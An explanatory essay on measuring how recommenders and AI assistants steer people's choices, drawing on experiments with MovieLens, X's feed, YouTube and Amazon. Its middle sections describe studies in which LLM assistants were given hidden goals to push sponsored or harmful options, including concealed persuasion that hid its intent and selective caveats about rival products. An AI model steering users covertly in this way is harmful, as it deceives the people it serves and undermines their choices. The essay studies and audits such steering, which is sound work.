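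The dataset also records the questions that users ignored and every recommendation they saw. Without the ignored questions, a researcher could easily mistake the films people like to give opinions about for the films they have opinions about.

This makes it possible to estimate what someone would have chosen without recommendations. In the researchers' model, a user picks whichever film has the highest expected value to her:

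choice without recommendations = the film n with the highest E[u(n)]

choice with recommendations = the film n with the highest E[u(n) | r]

Here u(n) is the value of film n to the user, E is her expectation and r is the set of recommendations she sees. In this model, a recommendation benefits the user only if it changes her choice. Suppose she expects to give one film 4 stars and another 3.5. A recommendation that raises her expected rating of the second film to 4.2 makes her switch, but one that raises it only to 3.9 teaches her something without changing her choice.

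The dataset doesn't replace the experiment, because MovieLens randomly chose many of the films it asked people about but not the films it recommended. Its ordinary algorithm picked the recommendations in this period, so they were again the films people were most likely to enjoy.

### A measure of displacement

A researcher could adapt the MovieLens method to measure displacement in a shop. Before shoppers see any recommendations, the researcher asks which products they have in mind, which gives each person's initial consideration set. The researcher then randomly assigns half the shoppers to use the recommender and the other half to use the same catalogue without it, and records what everyone chooses.

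Displacement = P(choice outside initial set | recommender) − P(choice outside initial set | no recommender)

If 45% of the shoppers who use the recommender choose something they didn't have in mind, compared with 30% of the control group, displacement is 15 percentage points. The control group matters because people also change their plans without a recommender, for example when they notice something on the shelf or find that the product they wanted is out of stock.

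The 15-point difference is a net effect. The recommender may have drawn 15% of shoppers away from their lists and affected nobody else, or it may have drawn away 25% and persuaded another 10% to stick with a product on their list. In principle, it could have moved up to 75% of shoppers either to or from a product on their list. Small samples add uncertainty. With 200 shoppers in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 to 24 points. With 1,000 in each, it would run from about 11 to 19.

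The measure also doesn't distinguish discovery from steering, because it only records whether the product was on the list. A shop whose extra purchases are spread over dozens of products that suit the buyers can score the same 15 points as a shop whose extra purchases are all from the house brand.

It would help to add a third group of shoppers, who use a recommender that ranks products only by how well they match the shopper, much as MovieLens does. If 43% of this group left their lists, neutral recommendations would account for 13 of the shop's 15 percentage points, leaving 2 to explain. But a shop could have the same displacement as the neutral recommender while sending people to different products, so the researcher still has to measure direction separately.

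### Does asking people change what they choose?

Asking shoppers what they have in mind may itself change their choices. Someone who has just listed two pairs of headphones may feel committed to them, or may think harder about what else is available.

The MovieLens experiment provides some evidence on whether asking a question changes behaviour, because exposure in that experiment consisted of a survey question. Asking about a film raised viewing from 1.2% to 1.4% by the strict measure, a much smaller effect than recommendations had. Asking people to list their own options is different from asking about a film they may never have heard of, and could well have a larger effect.

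Both groups answer the question, so if it changes everyone's behaviour equally, the effect cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's share from the other's. But if the question changes how people respond to the recommender, it biases the result. For example, shoppers who feel committed to their lists after answering would resist the recommender's suggestions, and measured displacement would be too low.

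A researcher can check for this by asking a random half of each group to list their options. The researcher can't calculate displacement for shoppers who made no list, but can compare how often they buy a promoted product in each group. Suppose the recommender raises purchases of that product by 12 percentage points among shoppers who made no list and by 8 among those who did. Listing then reduced the recommender's effect by a third, and the displacement figure probably understates its influence on ordinary customers.

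Asking a week in advance might weaken the sense of commitment, but people's lists may change in the meantime. A platform could instead infer the list from searches and page views. However, earlier recommendations will have influenced those searches, so the baseline would already include some of the steering.

### Switching X's feed on and off

The same problem affects experiments on social media feeds, where most users have already spent years with the algorithm. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in summer 2023. X let users choose between a chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reorders those posts and adds others from accounts they don't follow. The researchers could therefore pay people to use one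 or the other without X's cooperation.

Researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each of them to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, in each case comparing people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

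The findings about switching to the algorithmic feed come from the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed. Those who switched scored 4.7 percentage points higher on a measure of sharing Republican policy priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which guards against picking out whichever results looked striking. This index moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

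They detected no effect on which party people identified with, or on how much warmer people felt toward their own party than toward the other. Seven weeks may be too short to change loyalties that people have held for years.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these political attitudes. The averages for all four groups, in per cent, show the pattern:

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
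|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities (average score) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Does not view Zelensky positively | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on and people who had switched it off both looked much like those who had used it throughout. Only the people who stayed on the chronological feed looked different.

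A small sample can't explain the missing effect, because three times as many people took part in the switching-off half as in the switching-on half. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the combined index should have fallen by about 0.12, but it rose by 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04.

### Why switching off didn't undo the effect

The researchers attribute this to the accounts that people followed. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It also had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations.

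People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. This also changed their chronological feeds, which consist of posts from the accounts they follow. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had never switched. Long-standing users who switch the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, so they continue to see much of the same material.

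This changes how to read studies that only switch a feed's algorithm off, because they compare people who still have the algorithm with people who had it until recently. If its influence lasts, it still affects both groups, and the difference between them is close to zero however large the influence was. An experiment during the 2020 US election moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and found no detectable change in political attitudes. This shows only that removing the algorithm for a few months did little to people who had already used it, though many people took it as evidence that the algorithms had little political effect. Facebook's algorithm may still have had no political effect, but finding out would require people who hadn't yet used it, or a way to clear the accounts and habits people picked up from it. Gauthier and colleagues note that an experiment in which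 people left Facebook altogether in 2018 did reduce political polarisation, which fits their explanation, since leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

### Criticism of the X experiment

The main weakness of this explanation is that people weren't randomly assigned to their starting feeds. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news, and they may also have differed in ways that no survey recorded. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected reactions from four academics, all of whom considered the research rigorous. One, the philosopher Belén Laspra, pointed out that personality or strong political leanings could influence both which feed people pick and how they respond to a change.

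Gauthier and colleagues had addressed part of this objection in their paper. They reweighted each group to match the other's age, education and other recorded traits, and the difference between switching on and switching off remained. They concede that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) states that the accounts people kept following explain the difference, whereas Gauthier and colleagues claim only that these accounts help to explain it.

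The objection affects the comparison between the two halves much more than the result for switching the algorithm on. Chance decided which chronological users got the algorithm, so hidden traits can't explain the shift in their opinions. Those traits do limit how far the result extends, because it applies to the quarter of active users who had opted out of the default. Within that group, it applies mostly to Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test the difference between parties reliably.

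Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, cautioned that a seven-week experiment can't show what years of exposure would do. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán said that X changes its algorithm constantly, so the results could be different today. The experiment also took place before engagement on X jumped in 2024.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, thinks the algorithm promotes whatever gets attention, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be conservative content, and that the change in opinions was a by-product rather than X's aim. Posts in the algorithmic feed did have almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. But a feed that deliberately favoured conservative posts could change opinions in the same way as one that favoured popular posts, so the experiment can't determine which kind X used. The source code X had published a few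 months earlier can't determine this either because, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, a platform can modify its algorithm at any time, even during an experiment, without the researchers knowing.

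## Randomised experiments with assistants given a hidden goal

Gauthier and colleagues could switch X's feed on and off for their participants, but they couldn't see or change the feed's objective. Researchers who study AI assistants can set the objective themselves, because an assistant's instructions are ordinary text. They give a commercially available model a hidden goal, randomly assign participants to different versions of the assistant, and compare what people choose. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups must come from the researchers' instruction. However, that instruction may not resemble one that a company would write.

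### A choice between two novels

Werner and colleagues ran their experiment in January 2024 with 528 people in the UK. Participants chatted for ten minutes with an assistant running on GPT-4, then said which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy, *Norwegian Wood* or *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers chose books by the same author with similar prices and ratings so that few people would start with a strong preference. They randomly assigned which novel the assistant promoted. They instructed it to play up that book's strengths, play down its weaknesses and not lie, and changed only the titles between the two versions.

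One conversation shows how the assistant could do this honestly. A participant said they liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant, which had to promote *Norwegian Wood*, admitted that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy. It then asked whether the participant enjoyed trying something outside their usual genres. When the participant said yes, the assistant gave that as a reason to read *Norwegian Wood*. An assistant promoting *Kafka on the Shore* could have stopped after saying that it was closer to fantasy.

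About 36% of participants would have switched books under the opposite push. Werner and colleagues didn't test a neutral assistant, but argue that its result would always fall in the middle of the other two. It would probably fall between them, but not necessarily halfway. If it fell halfway, each push moved choices by 18 percentage points. If most people already leaned toward one novel, the push toward the other could account for nearly all of the 36 points.

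When asked afterwards, 39% of participants did not think the assistant had tried to influence them. Of those who did, 96% knew which book it had favoured, yet as a group they still tended to choose that book. The effect looked somewhat larger among people who hadn't noticed the influence, but the evidence for this difference was weak. Those who noticed may also have differed in other ways, since noticing wasn't randomly assigned.

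### Ratings before and after a conversation

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, recorded what people preferred both before and after the chat, whereas Werner and colleagues recorded it only afterwards. Their 233 participants each worked through three situations, either financial ones, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had four options, one that was best for the person described and three that were harmful in some way. The bad fitness trackers, for example, included a likely scam and one with a costly subscription. Participants rated all four options, talked to an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

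A neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. A manipulative assistant had a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option, and a third version had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. The table gives the percentage of cases in which participants switched.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
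| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |

The hidden goal therefore increased harmful switches in financial decisions by 33 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the same comparison, an increase of 26.5 points. The effect is large either way, but many people also switched to a harmful option after talking to the neutral assistant. The researchers suspect that the neutral assistant was itself biased, though people may also have changed their minds for other reasons.

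Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people, since adding a list of tactics made almost no difference. But the assistant without the list also had each participant's personality scores and was told to consider the weaknesses associated with them before replying. The result therefore shows that a list of tactics adds little when an assistant has already been told to consider people's weaknesses, but not what an assistant with only a commercial goal would do.

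The experiment was also small, with about 40 people in each of its six groups, and participants made decisions for an imaginary person. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so these two experiments are better evidence that such steering is possible than of how strong it is today.

### A bookshop with randomly chosen sponsors

In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues ran an experiment closer to real shopping. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and picked one, expecting to receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, while others described what they wanted to an assistant, which showed the five closest matches in a row. The assistant ran on one of five leading models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 235B.

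The software randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality or how well it matched the request. The five conditions differed in how the shop promoted the sponsored books.

| Condition | How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | At the top of each results page | 22.4 | 18.3 to 26.5 |
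| Chat placement | First in the row, with catalogue descriptions | 26.8 | 22.5 to 31.2 |
| Persuasion | Assistant urged people to choose them | 61.2 | 56.4 to 65.9 |
| Labelled persuasion | As above, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 50.6 to 60.4 |
| Concealed persuasion | Assistant urged people subtly and hid its intent | 40.7 | 35.9 to 45.5 |

The share of people who chose a sponsored book through search was not distinguishable from the 20% expected by chance, and moving from search to chat made little difference. Instructing the assistant to persuade raised that share by 34 percentage points over chat placement, which also put the sponsored book first. More than half of the people who chose a sponsored book under persuasion would therefore have chosen something else if the assistant had only placed it first.

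Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models and suggest that leading models in general can persuade shoppers. With only about 80 people per model in each condition, the sample was too small to show that the models were equally persuasive. Under open persuasion, the share of people choosing a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. Under concealment, the share with DeepSeek was 29%, with an interval from 19% to 39%, so DeepSeek may have had no effect in that condition.

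### Why the labels made little difference

Regulators usually respond to hidden advertising by requiring disclosure. In the labelled condition, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and every promoted book had a "Sponsored" label. The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the labels, a difference that chance could easily explain.

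Labels may still have an effect, since the uncertainty runs from a reduction of 15 points to an increase of 4. The two groups also weren't randomly assigned. The labelled group took part two weeks after the unlabelled one, though the researchers recruited both in the same way. But even a 15-point reduction would leave 46% of people choosing a sponsored book, far more than under chat placement.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't apply them to what the assistant said. A shopper can learn from a label on one book that someone has a stake in it, but not that the assistant's warnings about the other four come from the same instruction. Even with the labels, the assistant favoured the sponsored books about as much as before and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

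Concealing the persuasion reduced its effect much more than labelling did. An assistant that has to hide its intent can't push as hard, and its advantage over chat placement fell from 34 points to 14. Salvi and colleagues write that concealed persuasion doubled sponsored choices compared with placement, but by their own figures shoppers made sponsored choices about 1.5 times as often as with chat placement and 1.8 times as often as with search. A company would have to weigh the lost sales against a lower risk of shoppers noticing.

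### How many people noticed

After choosing a book, participants answered yes or no to whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. Salvi and colleagues combined the two answers into one score by giving zero to anyone who said no. For the persuasion condition, the calculation is

0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179

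since 22.3% noticed a bias and, on average, 80.1% of the books these people named were sponsored.

| | Noticed a bias (%) | Named books that were sponsored (%) | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 24.4 | 2.9 |
| Chat placement | 10.7 | 37.6 | 3.6 |
| Persuasion | 22.3 | 80.1 | 17.9 |
| Labelled persuasion | 39.9 | 87.3 | 35.1 |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6 | 68.0 | 9.5 |

The score of 17.9% is low mainly because most people noticed nothing. Those who did notice something were usually right about the books they named. The accuracy figure slightly overstates how well they did, because it leaves out the sponsored books they missed. Someone who saw four sponsored books and correctly named only one would score 100%.

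Some people will report bias whatever the assistant does. About 11% did so under chat placement, where the descriptions didn't favour any book, and most of the books they named weren't sponsored. The rate was about 12 percentage points higher in the persuasion group. Under concealed persuasion it was 4 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

This is far below the 61% who noticed in the experiment with the two novels. Werner and colleagues had told participants beforehand that the chatbot served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. They also offered a £2 bonus for correct answers about the steering, which gave participants a reason to think hard. With only two books and ten minutes of conversation, participants could also fairly easily see that the assistant kept returning to one of them. Finally, every participant in that experiment was talking to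 a biased assistant, so a person who suspects every chatbot would have counted as having detected the steering.

In Sabour and colleagues' financial situations, 13% of people who had talked to the manipulative assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive in their comments, compared with 29% of those whose manipulative assistant also had the list of tactics and nobody in the neutral group. Participants weren't asked about hidden motives, so these figures leave out anyone who was suspicious but didn't mention it.

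The three experiments measured different things: answering a paid question after a strong hint, answering an unpaid question without one, and volunteering a suspicion. The drop from 61% to 22% therefore can't show that newer models are better at hiding their intent. To find that out, researchers would have to test old and new models with the same questions and include an unbiased assistant to measure false alarms. Hints seem to matter, since the detection rate in the labelled condition was 40%. But most people who had read the warning and seen the labels still answered no, perhaps because they didn't think of openly sponsored recommendations as biased.

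Customer ratings would not have revealed the steering either. Participants in the bookshop rated their experience 4.16 out of 5 on average under both chat placement and persuasion, and were about equally confident that they had chosen a suitable book.

### Comparing how an assistant treats each option

The conversations contained clearer signs of steering than the participants' answers did. After reading samples of the conversations, the researchers listed eleven ways an assistant can make a book sound better or worse. Three language models then checked every description against the list, and the researchers counted a technique only if all three models found it. On a test sample of 75 descriptions, the models' joint judgements closely matched those of two researchers.

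For each conversation, Salvi and colleagues calculated

gap = average for sponsored books − average for the other books

In the persuasion condition, the assistant's description of the sponsored book was on average 67 words longer than the mean for the other four books. The assistant tied sponsored books to the user's tastes 65 percentage points more often than it did other books. It attached caveats or warnings to the other books 55 points more often, and gave them flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. It rarely made outright false claims in favour of sponsored books.

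An auditor could use this measure without seeing the assistant's instruction. The auditor can compare descriptions within each conversation, because the same assistant describes all five books to the same person in response to the same request. A single long description is weak evidence, since that book may suit the user better. But if an assistant writes more about one publisher's books across thousands of conversations, and keeps finding faults in everyone else's, it is probably favouring that publisher.

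The measure also works when people notice almost nothing. When the assistant concealed its persuasion, its descriptions of sponsored books were still 29 words longer than those of other books, and it still attached caveats to the other books 38 percentage points more often. But the gap in perfunctory descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, so an auditor who relied on that sign alone could have missed the steering.

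Real shops are harder to audit than this one. Salvi and colleagues knew which books had sponsors, while an outsider may have to guess. They also assigned sponsorship at random, so the gap for an unbiased assistant should have been close to zero. A real shop may promote products that are better than the rest and deserve longer descriptions. It may also list promoted products first, and an assistant may naturally write more about whatever comes first. The chat placement condition can't rule out that order effect, because it used the catalogue's descriptions instead of the assistant's own.

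In the experiment with the two novels, the assistant mentioned *Norwegian Wood* about 15 times per conversation when promoting it and 9 times when promoting its rival. The book's quality can't explain the difference, because the book was the same in both cases. Werner and colleagues could make this comparison because they controlled the assistant's instructions. An outside auditor would need another way to observe the assistant with and without the suspected goal.

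It is less clear which of these techniques changed people's choices. The experiment randomised the assistants' instructions, so it shows that the instruction to persuade caused both the unequal descriptions and the extra sponsored choices, but it did not randomise the descriptions themselves. Salvi and colleagues found that people chose sponsored books more often when the assistant had used more caveats and perfunctory descriptions for the alternatives, or had tied the sponsored books more closely to the user's tastes. They call these "partial associations rather than causal effects". For instance, a participant who showed early interest in a sponsored book may have prompted the assistant to praise it and warn against the others, but might have chosen it anyway.

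Caveats had the strongest link with sponsored choices, so the researchers suggested that criticising the alternatives works better than praising the sponsored book. They may be right, but almost every sponsored book received enthusiastic praise, so they had few conversations without such praise to compare. When they added measures of wording, such as length and confidence of tone, to the same analysis, no feature had a clear link with choices after they corrected for the number of features tested. They could settle the question by randomly forbidding some assistants to use caveats.

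### Second thoughts after the debriefing

When participants first chose between their book and a dollar, about a third kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. The table shows how many changed their minds once they knew which books were sponsored. The number who first kept the book is the published percentage multiplied by the size of each group.

| | Kept the book at first | Switched from book to dollar | Switched from dollar to book | Net loss among those who kept it |
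|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 133 | 10 | 5 | 4% |
| Chat placement | 122 | 14 | 1 | 11% |
| Persuasion | 152 | 26 | 5 | 14% |
| Labelled persuasion | 155 | 23 | 3 | 13% |
| Concealed persuasion | 154 | 24 | 3 | 14% |

Salvi and colleagues report these changes as a share of everyone in the condition. The share keeping the book fell by 5.2 percentage points under persuasion and 1.2 under search, an effect they call modest. But most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Only 37.6% of the persuasion group had kept theirs, so the 5.2-point drop reduced that share by about one-seventh.

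One in seven may understate how many steered people changed their minds, because the figures include people who had chosen a book without a sponsor, and the debriefing gave them little reason to reconsider. If 61% of the 152 people who kept a book had a sponsored one, that is about 93 people. If all 26 people who gave up their book came from this group, 28% of the group did so. The true share is probably lower, because some people change their minds for no particular reason, as some did under search.

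Most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning how the assistant had influenced them, and the researchers conclude that the assistant had created real conviction. The evidence for conviction is weaker than the evidence that most of these people kept their books. Before learning anything about sponsors, nearly two thirds of the persuasion group preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40.

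The choice between keeping the book and taking a dollar was also poorly suited to detecting many kinds of bad steering. If the assistant had steered a participant from her favourite book to her second favourite, she might well regret it but could still value the second book at more than a dollar. She would then keep it both times and be counted as standing by her choice. Letting participants swap their book for another they had seen would have tested for this kind of regret directly.

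The experiment also doesn't show why people gave up their book. They may no longer have wanted it, or they may have been annoyed to learn that a chatbot had favoured sponsors at all. The net loss was 11% under chat placement, where the assistant had only listed sponsored books first, and 14% under persuasion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labels didn't reduce the loss, even though people in that condition had known about the sponsors when they chose. Salvi and colleagues think these people learned much more from the debriefing than from the labels, since it presented the experiment as a study of manipulation.

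### How far the bookshop results extend

Participants visited the shop once and weren't spending their own money. People who return to the same assistant every week might learn to distrust it, or might come to rely on it more. Shoppers would probably be more careful buying a laptop or a pension than choosing a free novel. They could also look up reviews, which the researchers asked participants not to do.

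Random sponsorship made the effect easy to measure, but real advertising is usually targeted. A shop would promote romance novels to people who like romance. This would probably sell more books, as Salvi and colleagues point out, so the experiment may understate how many people a real shop could steer. But the buyers might also be happier with their books, so it may overstate how badly the shop would serve them.

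The instruction to persuade was also unusually blunt. It told the models to push sponsored books strongly and said that participants had consented to deception, so models that might refuse to manipulate ordinary customers could have complied. The experiment therefore measures what an operator could achieve with a cooperative model, not whether companies keep their promises about advertising. It also can't show how many people left with a book they hadn't considered, because nobody asked them what they had in mind when they arrived.

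### A larger experiment with Gemini 3 Pro

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers more countries and more serious subjects. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, using their company's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then discussed it with an assistant that had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. A comparison group read information cards instead. Since the cards also favoured one side, the results measure how much more influence the conversation had than one-sided reading, and probably understate the difference between the assistant and neutral advice.

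One version of the assistant was instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and fear or a false sense of urgency. Another had the same hidden goal but was given no such techniques and was instructed not to deceive anyone. On public policy, both versions changed people's views more than the cards did. On investments, they also made people more willing to put a small bonus, about a dollar in the US, into the strategy they had chosen. The researchers found no clear effect on whether people gave up part of a bonus to support a political cause or try a supplement. On health, only the version instructed to manipulate got more people to switch sides than the cards did. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a finding about American e-book readers may not hold elsewhere.

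Counting manipulative techniques can also mislead auditors about how much an assistant influences people. In the public policy conversations, a language model checked the assistants' replies for eight such techniques, including guilt trips and scare tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them, against 8.8% from the other. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views. The list of techniques also omits caveats about rival products and perfunctory descriptions of them, so an assistant that steered shoppers only by underselling the alternatives could pass such a check.

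## Observation of recommender systems in use

Outsiders who study a shop or feed that millions of people already use don't know what its operator wants, unlike researchers who give an assistant a hidden goal themselves. They also can't move customers to a different version. They rely almost entirely on black-box tests, which use only a system's inputs and outputs. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a review of 176 algorithm audits. Only one had inspected source code directly, and none had done so for a recommender system.

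Researchers who don't control the system need another source for a baseline. They can use scripted accounts, which software operates according to fixed rules, make the accounts behave differently, and compare what the platform shows each one. They can ask users to donate records of what they saw and did. Or they can look for a natural experiment, an event that changes one relevant factor for reasons unrelated to the question being studied.

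### Records donated by users

A donated record reflects a real person's tastes. In the 2023 experiment on X, for example, a browser extension recorded the posts that several hundred participants saw. But like any usage record, a donated record mixes those tastes with the system's influence.

Viewing histories also leave out recommendations that people ignored. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that a platform could therefore be recommending more extreme videos than its users' histories show. They add that people who watch a lot of extreme material are rare and unlikely to volunteer for studies.

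Old records are valuable for detecting changes in a recommender because nobody can collect last year's feed now. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes an audit of Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections, just before the platform changed substantially under Elon Musk. The algorithm affected how much election news, partisan material and low-quality information people saw, but these effects were small compared with the differences between users whose networks had different political leanings. The researchers offer the results as a baseline for measuring how the platform's influence has changed since.

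### Four copies of one viewer

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined real viewing histories with scripted accounts to separate YouTube's influence from its users' tastes. They selected 125 histories, each 120 videos long, from a panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Thirty-two belonged to people who watched almost only centrist news, and the other 93 to people with varying amounts of far-right viewing. Histories with far-right viewing made up about 1% of the total, so a random sample of 125 would have included hardly any.

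For each history, four logged-in accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the first 30 sidebar videos, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated this two or three times per history, because YouTube doesn't give identical recommendations even to identical accounts.

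They scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, with zero as the neutral point, and calculated

gap = score of the real person's videos − score of the videos chosen by the rule

The gap was positive for all three rules, meaning that the accounts that only followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan material than the real person. If YouTube were steering people toward partisan videos, the gap would have been negative.

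| Rule | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Top sidebar video | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 |
| Random sidebar video | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 |
| Random homepage video | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 |

These are the starting values in a model that also accounts for what the person had watched before. Every ten far-right videos among the first 60 added about 0.03 to the gap for the top sidebar video, roughly doubling it. For centrist viewers, the differences between the four accounts were small. YouTube was therefore steering the heaviest far-right viewers toward more moderate videos than they chose for themselves.

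In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, however long the history was. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts that had watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap the user's "preference", a stronger claim than the experiment can support. The real histories came from people who may have used YouTube for years, and earlier recommendations could have helped form the tastes that the scripted accounts copied. The X experiment had the same difficulty with long-standing users. The YouTube study can show that the recommender wasn't pushing these viewers further in 2021 and 2022, but not how they came to like far-right channels in the first place. YouTube had also substantially changed its algorithm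 in 2019, so the results don't contradict earlier complaints about it.

The accounts also picked videos at random, unlike people. A list of 30 videos can be moderate on average and still contain two extreme ones, which a viewer looking for them will find. Random picks measure the list as a whole but don't show what a particular person could easily find in it.

### When Amazon runs out of stock

Amazon sells products itself and also hosts other sellers. It keeps all the revenue from its own sales but only around 15% in commission from other sellers' sales, so it has a reason to recommend the products it sells itself. *Steering via Algorithmic Recommendations* (Chen and Tsai, 2021) tested whether Amazon's recommendations favor those products.

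Chen and Tsai studied Amazon's "Frequently Bought Together" box, which appears on a product's page and suggests up to two other products to buy with it. Amazon presents these suggestions as ordinary recommendations that no seller can pay for. Between December 2019 and February 2020, the researchers recorded the boxes of 6.7 million products five times, usually about ten days apart.

Among the most popular tenth of products, those that Amazon sold appeared in the recommendation boxes of 7.2 other products on average, and those sold only by outside companies appeared in 3.8. This difference doesn't establish steering, because Amazon may choose to stock the products that go best with others, and an algorithm that didn't favor Amazon would also recommend those products more.

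So Chen and Tsai looked at what happened when Amazon temporarily ran out of a product that another company still sold. The product, its reviews and its page stayed the same. If someone looking at a tent would find a particular lantern useful on Monday, they would find it just as useful on Thursday after Amazon's last lantern had gone. What changed was how much Amazon would earn from the sale. They estimated

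FBT = θ · A + γ · log(sales) + η · log(price) + pair + category and day

where FBT is 1 if the tent's page recommends the lantern at that time and 0 if it doesn't, and A is 1 while Amazon has the lantern for sale. The "pair" term absorbs everything permanent about the tent and the lantern, including how well they go together. The last term absorbs whatever affected all products of that type on that day, such as a rush on camping gear.

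When Amazon ran out of a product, the chance that it appeared in another product's recommendation box fell by an estimated 8 percentage points (θ = 0.08). This estimate applies only to pairs of products that Amazon had linked at least once during the study. The version published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* (Chen and Tsai, 2024) reports the same figure.

Chen and Tsai also show how such a result could arise without anyone at Amazon deciding to favour its own products. In their example, two candidates for the box each have a $10 margin. Shoppers would buy the first 5% of the time and the second 20%. Amazon sells the first alongside other companies and keeps about 70% of the margin on average, but only 15% on the second.

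| | Chance of sale | Amazon's share | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon also sells it | 5% | 70% | $0.35 |
| Only others sell it | 20% | 15% | $0.30 |

An algorithm that includes Amazon's profit in its objective would recommend the first product, although shoppers are four times as likely to buy the second.

### Other explanations for the Amazon result

Price probably doesn't explain the 8-point fall in the lantern's chance of being recommended when Amazon ran out, although the remaining sellers may charge more. Chen and Tsai's model already accounts for price, which had little effect on recommendations. A 20% increase lowered the chance of a recommendation by only about a quarter of a percentage point. By that estimate, the price would have to rise roughly 300-fold to lower the chance by 8 points.

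Their prices excluded shipping, so they reran the analysis after adding $37.87, more than what 99.9% of outside sellers charged for shipping, to the price of every product that Amazon had run out of. The result held. They also looked at products that outside companies sold through Amazon's own warehouses, where delivery and service are much the same as when Amazon is the seller. These products were still 6.5 percentage points less likely to be recommended when Amazon had run out of them.

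When Amazon ran out of the tent, it made a difference of only 0.1 points. It should have made a bigger difference if shoppers had simply lost interest in the pair, since the tent and the lantern would stop being a natural combination whichever one ran out. This lopsided pattern fits Amazon's interest well, because Amazon earns more by sending shoppers to products it sells but gains no such advantage from where they start.

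The size of the effect also varied with the sales that recommendations could bring in. It was larger when the box appeared on a more popular product's page and in the categories where the boxes seemed to generate the most sales. It was zero on pages that never filled both slots, where Chen and Tsai found no sign that recommendations increased sales.

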